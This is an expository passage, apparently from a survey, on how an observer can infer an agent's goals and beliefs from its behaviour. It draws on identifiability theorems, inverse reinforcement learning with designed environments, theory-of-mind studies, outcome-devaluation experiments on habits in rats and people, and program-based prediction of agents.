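An observer who already knows an agent's goal can learn a great deal about its beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem of Richens and Everitt using an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden condition determines which treatment works, and the observer can set the probability α that a patient has it.

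Suppose the agent wants only to cure patients, and knows that the standard treatment cures half of them and that the new treatment works only if the patient has the condition. As the observer raises α, the agent switches to the new treatment at 0.625. If *q* is the probability the agent gives to a cure when the condition is present, then 0.625*q* = 0.5, so *q* is 0.8.

The observer can repeat this with other variables until she has the agent's whole model of whatever affects its goal. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent's decision affects its reward but not the other variables. It requires the agent to choose well after every such intervention, including those that hide information from it. The observer recovers the exact probabilities and the network of causes if the agent's choices are always optimal, and her error is small if they are slightly worse. The theorem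 shows that the agent's choices determine this network, but not that the agent represents it internally.

Levine also describes a later theorem, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, that an observer can estimate an environment's transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues goals with many steps. The error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of smaller goals in the chains the agent can handle.

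Neither theorem works if the goal is unknown. In the treatment example, suppose the new treatment has side effects, so the agent values a cure by it at *w* and a cure by the standard treatment at 1. The switch at 0.625 then shows only that *qw* = 0.8. The agent might believe that the new treatment cures 80% of patients with the condition and not mind the side effects, or it might believe that the treatment always works and dislike them. Levine points out that recovering both the goal and the model from behaviour is impossible, even in principle, without further assumptions.

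### How far an observer can still predict new behaviour

An observer may be able to predict what an agent will do without knowing exactly what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well she can predict its choices in a new setting when she can see how well each outcome serves its goal but can't see its model of the world. They assume that the agent takes the best action according to its model, and that the model correctly predicts the result of every action in the original setting.

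In their example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and its goal is for the patient to recover. In the original setting, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 cures all of these patients, and treatment 0 cures half of them. The developers now want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to this level.

The data show how the treatments work for the 40% who already had this level, but not for the 60% whose blood pressure the drug changes. Depending on its model, the system could expect either treatment to cure none of that 60%, or all of them. For treatment *d* and blood pressure *z*, the recovery rate it expects with the drug must lie between

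P_d(*z*, recovery) and P_d(*z*, recovery) + 1 − P_d(*z*)

This is between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. Since the ranges overlap, the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose. If more than two-thirds of the original patients had shared this blood pressure, with the same cure rates, the ranges wouldn't overlap and she could rule out treatment 0.

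The next table gives limits on how much better the system could expect treatment 1 to be than treatment 0, under different assumptions. A negative number means it expects treatment 0 to be better.

| Situation | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The system's model is exactly right in the original setting | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Its model may be slightly wrong there | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| Its real goal is something else, which is met at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers | −0.64 | 0.82 |
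| There is no drug, but 90% of the new patients have this blood pressure for unknown reasons | −0.55 | 1.00 |
| Blood pressure changes in some completely unknown way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last case, Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of earlier behaviour lets the observer rule out any decision. In the third row, she can still set limits without knowing the system's exact goal, but only if she knows how closely that goal is related to the patients' recovery. Otherwise, the limits are again −1 and 1.

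Even an observer who knows the agent's goal can't tell from its behaviour whether it considers its own decisions fair, if fairness means that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. The same behaviour is compatible with any belief about that hypothetical case. The observer can learn more about what the agent will do by watching it in several settings, and Bellot and colleagues show that the limits on her predictions become tighter if the agent's model is also right in settings where somebody has deliberately fixed some of the variables.

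## What does removing or adding an object reveal about a goal?

At the junction with the locked door, an agent should start towards the key whether it wants the gem or the key itself. With a β of 10 and equal priors, an observer who had seen that one step gave the gem a probability of 0.38, the apple 0.12 and the key 0.50. She could wait to see what the agent does next, or she could change the situation so that the goals lead to different actions.

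Suppose she opens the door and puts the agent back at the junction without the key. The agent no longer needs the key to reach the gem, so a gem-seeker should walk straight to the gem, while a key-seeker should still fetch the key. If the agent steps towards the gem, she multiplies each goal's earlier probability by the chance of that step under that goal, which is 0.635 for the gem, 0.167 for the apple and 0.150 for the key. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.72 for the gem, 0.06 for the apple and 0.22 for the key. If the agent had stepped towards the key again, the key's probability would have risen to 0.80. The calculation assumes that the agent has the same goal in both trials and knows the door is open.

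A second situation helps even more when the agent rarely makes mistakes. If β is 100 and the door is locked, watching the agent set off for the key, however often, would hardly show whether its goal is the gem or the key, whereas watching it take one step with the door open would make the goal almost certain.

Some changes are more useful than others. The table gives the chance that the observer's best guess about the goal will be right after she sees one more first step, again with a β of 10. Before that step, the chance is 0.50.

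| Second situation | Chance that her best guess is right |
|---|---|
| Door still locked, nothing changed | 0.53 |
| Key removed | 0.50 |
| Gem removed | 0.60 |
| Door opened | 0.67 |

Removing the key doesn't help the observer tell whether the agent wants the gem or the key itself. Without the key, a gem-seeker and a key-seeker both have nothing left to walk to, so they wander in the same way. The observer can learn that the key matters to the agent, because an apple-seeker would carry on as before, but not why it matters.

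### Goals that survive every situation

If the agent never makes mistakes, the observer can use Ng and Russell's condition to rule out some reward functions from each policy they see. The true reward function has to fit the agent's behaviour in every environment, so the observer keeps only the reward functions that fit all the observed policies.

For example, when the agent fetched the gem from behind the locked door, its choice showed that the apple's reward was at most 0.590 times the gem's. Suppose the observer then moves the apple to one step from the junction, and the agent takes it. The apple is now worth 0.9 of its reward and the gem is still worth 0.430 of its own, so the apple's reward must be at least 0.478 times the gem's. Together, the two trials place the ratio between 0.478 and 0.590.

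Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why a goal can remain uncertain. One is representational unidentifiability, which covers what no experiment can settle. Experiments cannot determine the scale of the rewards or any constant added to them, but in Amin and Singh's setting these are only a choice of units. Experiments also cannot rule out the all-zero reward function, so Amin and Singh require a method to find the right goal only when the agent has one.

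Experimental unidentifiability means that the observer hasn't yet tried an environment in which two goals lead to different behaviour. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square *x* in a maze. It may want only *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square *y* on the way. If the observer moves some walls, she can see whether the agent goes out of its way to visit *y*. By making the route to *x* longer, she can find out how much *y* is worth compared with *x*. Their agent settles for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4.

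Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any environment can reduce this second kind of uncertainty as far as she likes. The observer first divides the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. She finds the worst state in the same way.

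She then offers the agent a choice in each remaining state between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent gambles, she raises α in the next experiment, and if it stays, she lowers α. The α at which the agent is indifferent determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Comparisons without gambles would show only the order of the rewards.

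The number of experiments grows only as log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough. But the observer sees the agent's whole policy in each experiment, which can include a separate choice in every state. With only one trajectory per experiment, she would need many more experiments. She would also have to be able to send the agent from any state to any other, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic.

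They therefore consider an observer who must choose from a limited set of environments. Their greedy method chooses the environment that would rule out the most remaining reward functions if the agent's behaviour there were as uninformative as possible. An experiment never rules out more later than it would have earlier, which lets them prove a limit on how many more experiments the greedy method needs than the best possible strategy. For instance, if the best strategy could guarantee a certain result in 5 experiments, the greedy method would need at most about 23 to guarantee nearly the same result, with a shortfall of no more than 1% of the total volume of possible reward functions.

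They tested the method with a simulated animal in 10-by-10 mazes. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They compare these rewards to food pellets and shiny objects in a mouse's cage. The observer could build walls and had to work out the reward of every square. The table gives her largest error for any square, averaged over 20 simulations in which she saw the animal's full policy.

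| How the observer chose the mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One maze, the best result from many that they tried | Over 5 |
| 25 mazes, chosen at random | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes, chosen by the greedy method | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, chosen by the greedy method | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the smaller rewards, so an observer who used random mazes could still have missed one of the shiny objects. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because most random mazes were alike and gave no new information.

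### How different do the situations have to be?

An agent that makes mistakes in a known way reveals more, so two environments can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that gets a small bonus for varying its actions. It chooses by the same kind of exponential formula as the soft-optimal agent, with a known β. They first write out every reward function that fits the agent's policy in a single environment. For any numbers *v*(*s*) that we care to choose, the reward function

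R(*s*, *a*) = (1/β) log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*)

makes π the best policy and gives each situation the value *v*(*s*). So behaviour in a single environment can't tell us what any situation is worth to the agent. The agent may have taken an action for its immediate reward or for the situation it leads to, and the policy reflects only the sum of the two.

In a second environment, the agent's actions lead to different situations but earn the same immediate rewards. The formula must then give the same reward function in both environments. With 100 states and four actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to an added constant. They also fix its scale, because β is known. Changing only the discount factor can also work, since it changes how much future rewards count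 but leaves the immediate rewards the same.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to check in advance whether two environments differ enough. The observer arranges their transition probabilities and discount factors in one large matrix. If there are *n* states, the matrix must contain 2*n* − 1 independent columns. In one example, two grids of 100 squares had the same layout, but 40% of moves went to a random neighbouring square in one and 20% in the other. This difference was enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. The check is sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, so an observer who has to estimate them needs some margin.

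Rolland and colleagues also prove that some goals remain hidden however many environments the observer tries. This happens whenever part of the situation changes regardless of what the agent does. If an agent can't affect whether it gets wet or how much rain it experiences, it behaves the same whether or not it gets a reward when it rains. Removing the rain wouldn't help, because the agent would still have no choice to make about it. To learn whether the agent likes rain, the observer would have to let it choose between a rainy place and a dry one.

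An observer who can't identify an agent's reward function may still be able to predict its behaviour in a new environment. In one test, wind pushed the agent an extra step in a random direction. The researchers observed it under four patterns of wind and couldn't identify its reward function, but the one they inferred gave the right policy under a new pattern. Rolland and colleagues show that an inferred reward function gives the right policy in a new environment if and only if watching the agent there would reveal nothing further about its goal.

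### Which situation should the observer try next?

Watching people perform a task often takes a lot of effort, while moving an object or adding an obstacle may be easy. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze with three goal squares and some squares of lava. If the maze never changes, the agent always goes to the nearest goal, so the observer never learns about the other two. The paper's method changed the maze after each trial and found all the goals and most of the lava in three rounds.

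After combining the trials as we did at the junction, it looks for the environment in which a policy based on its current beliefs would, on average, fall furthest short of the best policy. This avoids wasting trials on squares that no sensible agent would visit. It also tends to avoid impossible mazes, because even the best policy does badly in them, so other policies can't fall far short of it.

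Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environments that would add most to what the observer already knows about the goal. With 100 random mazes, this method did as well after 20 trajectories as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The advantage came from avoiding repetition. Choosing between environments made no difference in another test, where they all revealed the same information.

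Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of their method that first tries every environment in turn, but the version that did best in the mazes skipped this stage, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. That version also often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any of the goals. If the agent moves about evenly in such a maze, it shows no preference among the squares it can reach. This inference depends on the agent behaving exactly as modelled, and a person or an animal in an impossible maze might give up instead.

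### Reading a comparison

These methods start with a list of possible goals or features. But an experimenter studying a real animal, person or AI system can often only compare its behaviour with the object present and with it absent, and has several explanations for the result.

She first has to check that the key affects what the agent does. With a β of 10, an apple-seeker takes a wrong first step on one trial in three. Two trials in the same situation would begin with different steps about half the time, so she can learn very little from one trial with the key and one without. She needs many of each, and she should mix the two kinds in case the agent learns or gets tired.

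If the agent does behave differently when the object is there, the next test depends on what she suspects.

| Why behaviour might change | Next test | Result that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants the object itself | Make it useless for anything else, for instance by opening the door | The agent still fetches the key |
| The object is useful | Make it useless in the same way | The agent ignores the key |
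| The agent fears the object | Move it, and make the way round it longer | The detour follows the object, and the agent accepts the longer walk |
| The object is informative | Give the agent the information in advance | The agent stops going to read the sign |
| The object is merely distracting | Replace it with a lookalike that the agent knows is worthless | The agent still stops to look |

The agent has to be able to tell that the lookalike key is fake. Otherwise even a gem-seeker will fetch it, so the first trial shows only whether the agent noticed the fake. The useful comparison comes after the agent has found that the key doesn't turn.

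An observer who sees behaviour change also learns little about how much the object is worth. An agent with a weight of 0.64 on the gem takes a completely different path when the key is removed, though the key is worth only about 0.013 to it. To measure the key's worth, the observer can move it further away until the agent stops fetching it. This agent takes the apple instead if the key is one step further away. An agent with a weight of 0.9 on the gem would keep fetching the key until it was eight steps further away.

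It is harder to interpret a comparison in which nothing changes, because there are so many ways for an object to make no difference.

| Why behaviour might not change | Next test | Result that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is indifferent to the object | Put a cost on whatever it does instead | It still doesn't go to the object |
| There is a substitute | Remove both objects | Its behaviour changes only when both are missing |
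| The agent has had enough for now | Test it again after it has gone without | It now goes to the object |
| The agent doesn't know about the object | Move the object into view | It starts to use the object |
| The agent can't reach the object | Open a way to it | It goes to the object |

For example, removing the gem does not change the behaviour of an agent that gives it a weight of 0.6, or of one with no interest in it. If the observer moves the apple two steps further away, the agent that cares about the gem turns towards the key, while the other still walks to the apple.

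An object can also have worth without changing the agent's behaviour if it lies on a route the agent would take anyway, as the square *y* does in Amin and Singh's maze. Moving the object off that route shows whether the agent will leave the route to reach it.

None of these tests is conclusive alone, because something else in the tables could explain the result. If the observer opens the door and the agent still fetches the key, it may want the key itself, or it may not have noticed that the door is open. The observer could show it the open door and repeat the test. If the agent then leaves the key alone, it fetched the key the first time because it didn't know the door was open.

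### A detour for something that isn't there

An agent can also reveal a preference for an absent object by going to look for it. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) examines how people interpret such a search.

In one example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

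Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best. He passes the Korean truck, which shows that he hopes to find something better, and turns back when he sees the Lebanese truck, which shows that he wasn't hoping for that one. The only remaining explanation for the detour is that he hoped to find the Mexican truck, which appears nowhere in the scene. An observer who assumed that people always walk directly to what they want would miss this.

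In the experiment, 16 people watched animations of this kind and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The researchers compared the ratings for 73 scenes with a model that calculates which combinations of desires and beliefs best explain the path. In the model, the student sees only what is in his line of sight, and each step makes a path slightly less worthwhile. He is more likely to choose better actions, but doesn't always choose the best one.

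They also tested three simpler models. In one, the student always knew where the trucks were, and in another, walking took him no effort. The third used only his movements towards or away from each spot, with ten weights fitted to people's answers. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings.

| Model | What he likes | What he expected to find |
|---|---|---|
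| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| He always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second row shows why the observer has to consider what the student knows. A student who already knew the Mexican truck was absent would have had no reason to walk around the building. The third row shows why effort matters, since a detour is evidence of a preference only if the student would rather not walk so far.

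The evidence for the full model is weaker than it looks in the table. The 73 scenes fell into seven types, and people's ratings of what the student liked hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers allowed for the type of scene, the model's predictions for individual scenes no longer helped explain these ratings. The movement model also predicted people's ratings of the student's expectations almost as well as the full model did, although its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed the finer differences.

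Some of the scenes differed only in whether there was a truck in the far spot. If the student looked, found the spot empty and returned to the Korean truck, people couldn't tell whether he had wanted Lebanese or Mexican food. If he saw the Lebanese truck there and still returned to the Korean one, they could tell that his favourite was probably Mexican. If he went straight to the Korean truck without looking, a truck in the far spot made no difference to people's ratings, as we would expect, because he couldn't have known it was there.

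We can't infer from the detour alone how much the student wanted the Mexican truck or how confident he was of finding it. Suppose he loses 10 units of value if he walks there and back for nothing, and gains D units, after allowing for the extra walk, if the truck is there. If he thinks the chance of finding it is *p*, the detour is worthwhile when *p*D is greater than 10(1 − *p*). D must therefore be more than 10 if he thinks the chance is even, and more than 90 if he thinks it is one in ten.

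Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, illustrate the same problem with the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have expected it to be closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due back the next day, he may have come only to use the return box, in which case the locked door doesn't matter to him.

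An observer could separate the student's desires from his expectations by posting a list of the day's trucks on his office door. He would then know before he set out whether the Mexican truck was there. If he walked past the Korean truck only on days when the list included the Mexican one, the observer could be much more confident that he preferred the Mexican truck. She could then make the detour longer to find out how strong that preference was.

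In a second experiment, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues told people the agent's preferences and asked them to work out where each food cart was. The agent liked the Afghan cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, but the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. The participants couldn't see any of the carts. In one scene, the agent looked at the north spot, walked on until it could see the west spot, then went back and ate at the north cart. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghan cart was in the west but closed.

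Across 19 such scenes, the full model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's answers, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the simpler models. People's answers and the model's predictions were both less certain when the agent turned back more than once, since it might have left a cart because it preferred another or because that cart was closed.

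## How can pursuit of a goal be told from a habit?

Suppose an agent has walked from the junction to the apple a thousand times. It may still want the apple, or it may turn down that path out of habit whenever it stands at the junction. An observer can test this by making apples worthless to the agent while leaving the junction unchanged. If the agent takes the path to get the apple, it should stop before it has walked to a single worthless one, but if it acts from habit, it will set off as before. Removing the key or the gem wouldn't help the observer decide, because the agent would be expected to behave the same way in either case.

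Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), an agent's behaviour should change directly only if the agent knows that its action produces the outcome and can judge the outcome by its present needs.

### Mazes and levers

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an early experiment of this kind in 1930, though they made the outcome better rather than worse. Their rats had one trial a day in a maze. One group found food at the end every day, and another found nothing there until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary, the second group did as well as the first on day 12. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use what they knew, which is known as latent learning. Someone who watched only the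 first ten days could easily have concluded that they hadn't learned the way.

In an experiment reported in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then made this reward less appealing to some of the rats by pairing the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting pellets, the first group also pressed it less.

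Withholding the pellets is essential. If a press produced a pellet that now tasted disgusting, the rat could learn from the bad experience to press less, even if its pressing were a habit.

However, rats don't always change their behaviour immediately. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats fell ill once after drinking a sugar solution. The rats kept pressing the lever for the solution unless they could taste it again before the test. Balleine and Dickinson favour the explanation that a rat has to taste the sugar again to discover that it now dislikes it. The psychologist Robert Rescorla, by contrast, had found that a single illness was enough to reduce lever pressing without another taste.

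Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might depend on how close the action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats had the injection straight afterwards and the other half six hours later, a delay that earlier work had shown to leave the sugar's value intact. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats with the immediate injection performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats had the immediate injection, and half tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it reduced the first action and made no difference to the second.

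So an observer who had tested only the first action, without letting the rats taste the sugar, might have called it a habit. The rats would have been like the gem-seeker that walks past the key because it thinks the door is open. Before concluding that an agent doesn't care about an outcome, the observer has to check that the agent knows the outcome has lost its value.

### A cue for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats' response to a cue can change without any new tasting. The rats learned that whenever a metal lever briefly appeared, an unpleasant taste as salty as the Dead Sea would follow, and they came to avoid the lever. Robinson and Berridge then depleted the rats' sodium, a state in which salt becomes attractive. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although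 they had never tasted salt that strong without finding it disgusting.

The rats couldn't have remembered an earlier time when they needed salt and the lever led to something good. As *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains, laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, because their food contains plenty of it. If the rats had stored only how good or bad things were after the lever appeared, that record would have been entirely bad. They must have remembered that the lever meant salt, and their new need for salt must have changed how they responded to the lever.

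This shows that the worth of a cue can change with an animal's needs, but it's weaker evidence that the rats were pursuing a goal, because they had not learned to gnaw to get salt. In the experiments with two actions, Balleine and colleagues attribute the quick change in the second action to a similar process, in which the things an animal associates with a reward become more or less attractive as the reward does. They think the first action depends on what the animal has learned about the reward by consuming it.

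Cues can also have the opposite effect. De Wit and colleagues review experiments in which people could press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms. A picture that people associated with popcorn made them more likely to press the popcorn key, and such cues seem to influence people even when they no longer want the food. Without the cues, the same people adjusted their choices to what they now wanted. A picture on the screen can therefore affect whether someone appears to act from habit.

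### What the agent has stored

Reinforcement learning can explain why some agents adapt at once and others don't. The simplest kind of agent stores a value for each action and adjusts it after acting. Such an agent might have learned that the first step towards an apple is worth 0.729. If the apple's reward then drops to 0, that stored value stays the same. When the agent first reaches the worthless apple, it corrects only the value of the last step. On the next trial, the first step still has a value of 0.729, so the agent sets off towards the apple again.

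A planning agent instead stores a model of the environment, including where each path leads, and works out the value of an action when it has to choose. Once it knows that the apple is worthless, it immediately calculates that walking to it is worth 0.

Latent learning is hard to explain with stored action values alone. There was no food for the first ten days, so the rats had no food reward from which to learn these values. On day 11 a rat could have learned that the last turn before the food was a good one, but that wouldn't explain why it ran the whole maze so well on day 12. A system that remembers its route could raise the value of every turn on it at once, but that would include the wrong turns the rat took that day.

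An agent that uses the successor representation falls between these two kinds of system. The successor representation is the table of expected future visits from which Barreto and colleagues developed successor features. As *Reward Bases* points out, an agent with this table can recalculate every value as soon as the rewards change. It can do this without planning. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, it can learn the table by the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that other systems use to learn action values. So an agent that adapts at once to a devalued outcome isn't necessarily planning.

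But the table goes out of date when the routes change. Suppose a gem-seeker has always had to fetch the key. We put the agent beside the door, let it find that the door is now open, and return it to the junction without the key. A planner walks straight to the gem. An agent with the stored table fetches the key unnecessarily, because it hasn't yet walked the new route from the junction and still expects to reach the gem soonest by way of the key. In the earlier test with the open door, an observer who saw a second step towards the key gave the key goal a probability of 0.80. She would be wrong about this agent, which is pursuing the gem but relying on habitual predictions about how to reach it.

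### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and her colleagues tested whether people make this kind of mistake. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task, in which people first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. For example, the sequence A, B, C might lead to 10 points, and D, E, F to 1 point. Most people should then prefer to start at A.

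In the second stage, people start from B or E and never see A or D. In one condition the rewards have swapped, so C now leads to 1 point and F to 10. In the other the routes have swapped, so B now leads to F and its 1 point, while E leads to C and its 10. Finally, people choose between starting at A and starting at D. In both conditions they should now choose D.

| What the agent has stored | Choice after the rewards change | Choice after the routes change |
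|---|---|---|
| The value of each starting picture | A | A |
| How often each later picture follows each starting picture | D | A |
| Which picture comes directly after which | D | D |

Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, as the middle row predicts. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* adds that people also had difficulty when a change in rewards called for a different choice later in the sequence. This is also consistent with the middle row, because the stored predictions hold only if the agent keeps choosing as it did before. Momennejad and colleagues called this reliance on stored predictions "a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

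The pattern doesn't prove that people use such a table, because a planner that learns quickly about rewards and slowly about routes would make similar mistakes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares the choices of 130 low-risk drinkers with those of simulated models, including a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. An experimenter could distinguish this planner from an agent with a stored table by showing people the new routes many more times. The planner would eventually learn them and choose D, but the agent with the table would still choose A until it had started from A again.

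### Does practice turn a goal into a habit?

Rats trained for longer on the lever often keep pressing it after the food has lost its value. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually links the lever directly to pressing, until the outcome no longer affects whether the rat presses.

When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the evidence, only one experiment had shown the same effect of practice in people. In that experiment, from 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

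De Wit and colleagues tried to produce such an effect in five experiments with a total of 304 people. In the first two, people pressed a pedal to avoid a mild shock or an unpleasant noise, and the experimenters then visibly disconnected one of the electrodes or earpieces. In the third, people earned coins, some of which later became worthless. The last two followed Tricomi's procedure closely. In the table, a Bayes factor above 1 favours the hypothesis that extra training makes no difference to how people respond to the loss of value, and a Bayes factor below 1 favours the hypothesis that it does.

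| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | 1.77 |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.71 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | 4.04 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

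People did respond to the change in value. In the shock experiment, they pressed the pedal 74% less for the disconnected electrode and only 2% less for the other. But longer training didn't reliably weaken this response. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, because people with 48 trials per cue adapted differently from those with 4. However, people with 96 trials, who should have had the strongest habits, didn't adapt differently from those with 4.

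The first two Bayes factors are close to 1, so those experiments provide little evidence either way. The other three are moderate evidence that the extra training made no difference. De Wit and colleagues accept that longer training might have produced habits. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, and as many as 254. They also note that rats remain sensitive to the outcome for longer if they have a choice of actions during training, as people did in three of the five experiments. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder for them to think about what they wanted.

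Later researchers have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* replaced the laboratory experiment with a game on people's phones. With longer training, people became less sensitive to the reward's loss of value. But the most engaged players, who had practised more and earned more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed, so practice alone can't explain why habits form.

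*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produced inflexible responses in about an hour, though the researchers had to exclude around half the participants in one experiment. A change to the task reduced exclusions to about 30% but made the effect of training slightly less reliable. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which the reward kept its value but responding now prevented it. This test also failed to show that people had formed habits.

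These failures don't undermine the devaluation test as a way to detect goal pursuit. If an agent stops working for an outcome as soon as it knows the outcome is worthless, its action must have depended on the outcome. An agent that carries on is harder to interpret. De Wit and colleagues point out that it may have a strong habit, or an ordinary habit that it is poor at overriding. They think the second explanation fits people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In an earlier study, after long training, these people pressed the pedal more often than others did even though the shock had been disconnected.

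There is also little evidence in people that a habit is just a stored action value. If it were, people who rely more on stored values in other tasks should adapt less well after an outcome is devalued. Two studies that de Wit and colleagues cite found no such relationship, although people who planned more did adapt better. In the phone experiment, an exploratory analysis linked reliance on stored values to pursuing the goal rather than to habit.

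Varying the situation as well as the outcome can make the evidence clearer. De Wit and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were given stale popcorn in a cinema or a meeting room. Those who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more than the others in the cinema, but not in the meeting room. If they had eaten more because they liked stale popcorn, they would have done so in the meeting room too, so the cinema itself must have prompted them to eat.

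### Predicting people from scripts

If much of what people do is routine, an observer may be able to predict it without working out their goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of somebody who steps into a crosswalk. We can expect this person to walk to the other side without knowing their destination, because we know the usual script for crossing a road.

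Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that would reproduce the behaviour seen so far. It then compares the programs using Bayes' rule, as the observer at the junction compared goals. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and shares the remaining ε among the other actions, so one wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out. It predicts the agent's next action by running the most probable programs and combining their outputs.

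Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a small grid with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the edge or carrying a green block to a corner, and also asked ten people to act out the same tasks. A third test used language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. The table gives the percentage of actions predicted correctly, over a run of about ten future actions in the grid and for only the next action in the house. Each figure is the method's best result across three language models and, for ROTE, across four settings as well. AutoToM is a rival system that infers beliefs and goals.

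| Agents | Random guess | Language model asked directly | AutoToM | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid | 17 | 34.0 | 20.2 | 52.2 |
| People in the grid | 17 | 17.6 | 15.6 | 32.9 |
| Language-model agents in the house | 5 | 33.3 | 5.0 | 53.7 |

ROTE clearly predicts best, but this comparison is a poor test of whether inferring goals helps prediction. AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the three rows, and with two of the three language models it scored 0 throughout. An observer who inferred goals competently should have done better, at least for an agent carrying a green block to a corner.

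Human observers provide a better comparison. Jha and colleagues asked 25 people to predict the next five moves of the people in the grid. Overall, ROTE predicted the next move as accurately as the observers did. It was more accurate on repetitive tasks, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. The observers were much more accurate on tasks with a clear aim, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, though they also did better on one of the patrols. The observers had an advantage, because they first saw three other examples of the same agent's behaviour and ROTE saw none.

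ROTE's programs can also carry over to a new situation. Given 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour in one grid, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different grid without revising the programs. Its predictions were less accurate than in the original grid but more accurate than those of competing methods. A program that refers to walls or green blocks can carry over because it responds to them wherever they are.

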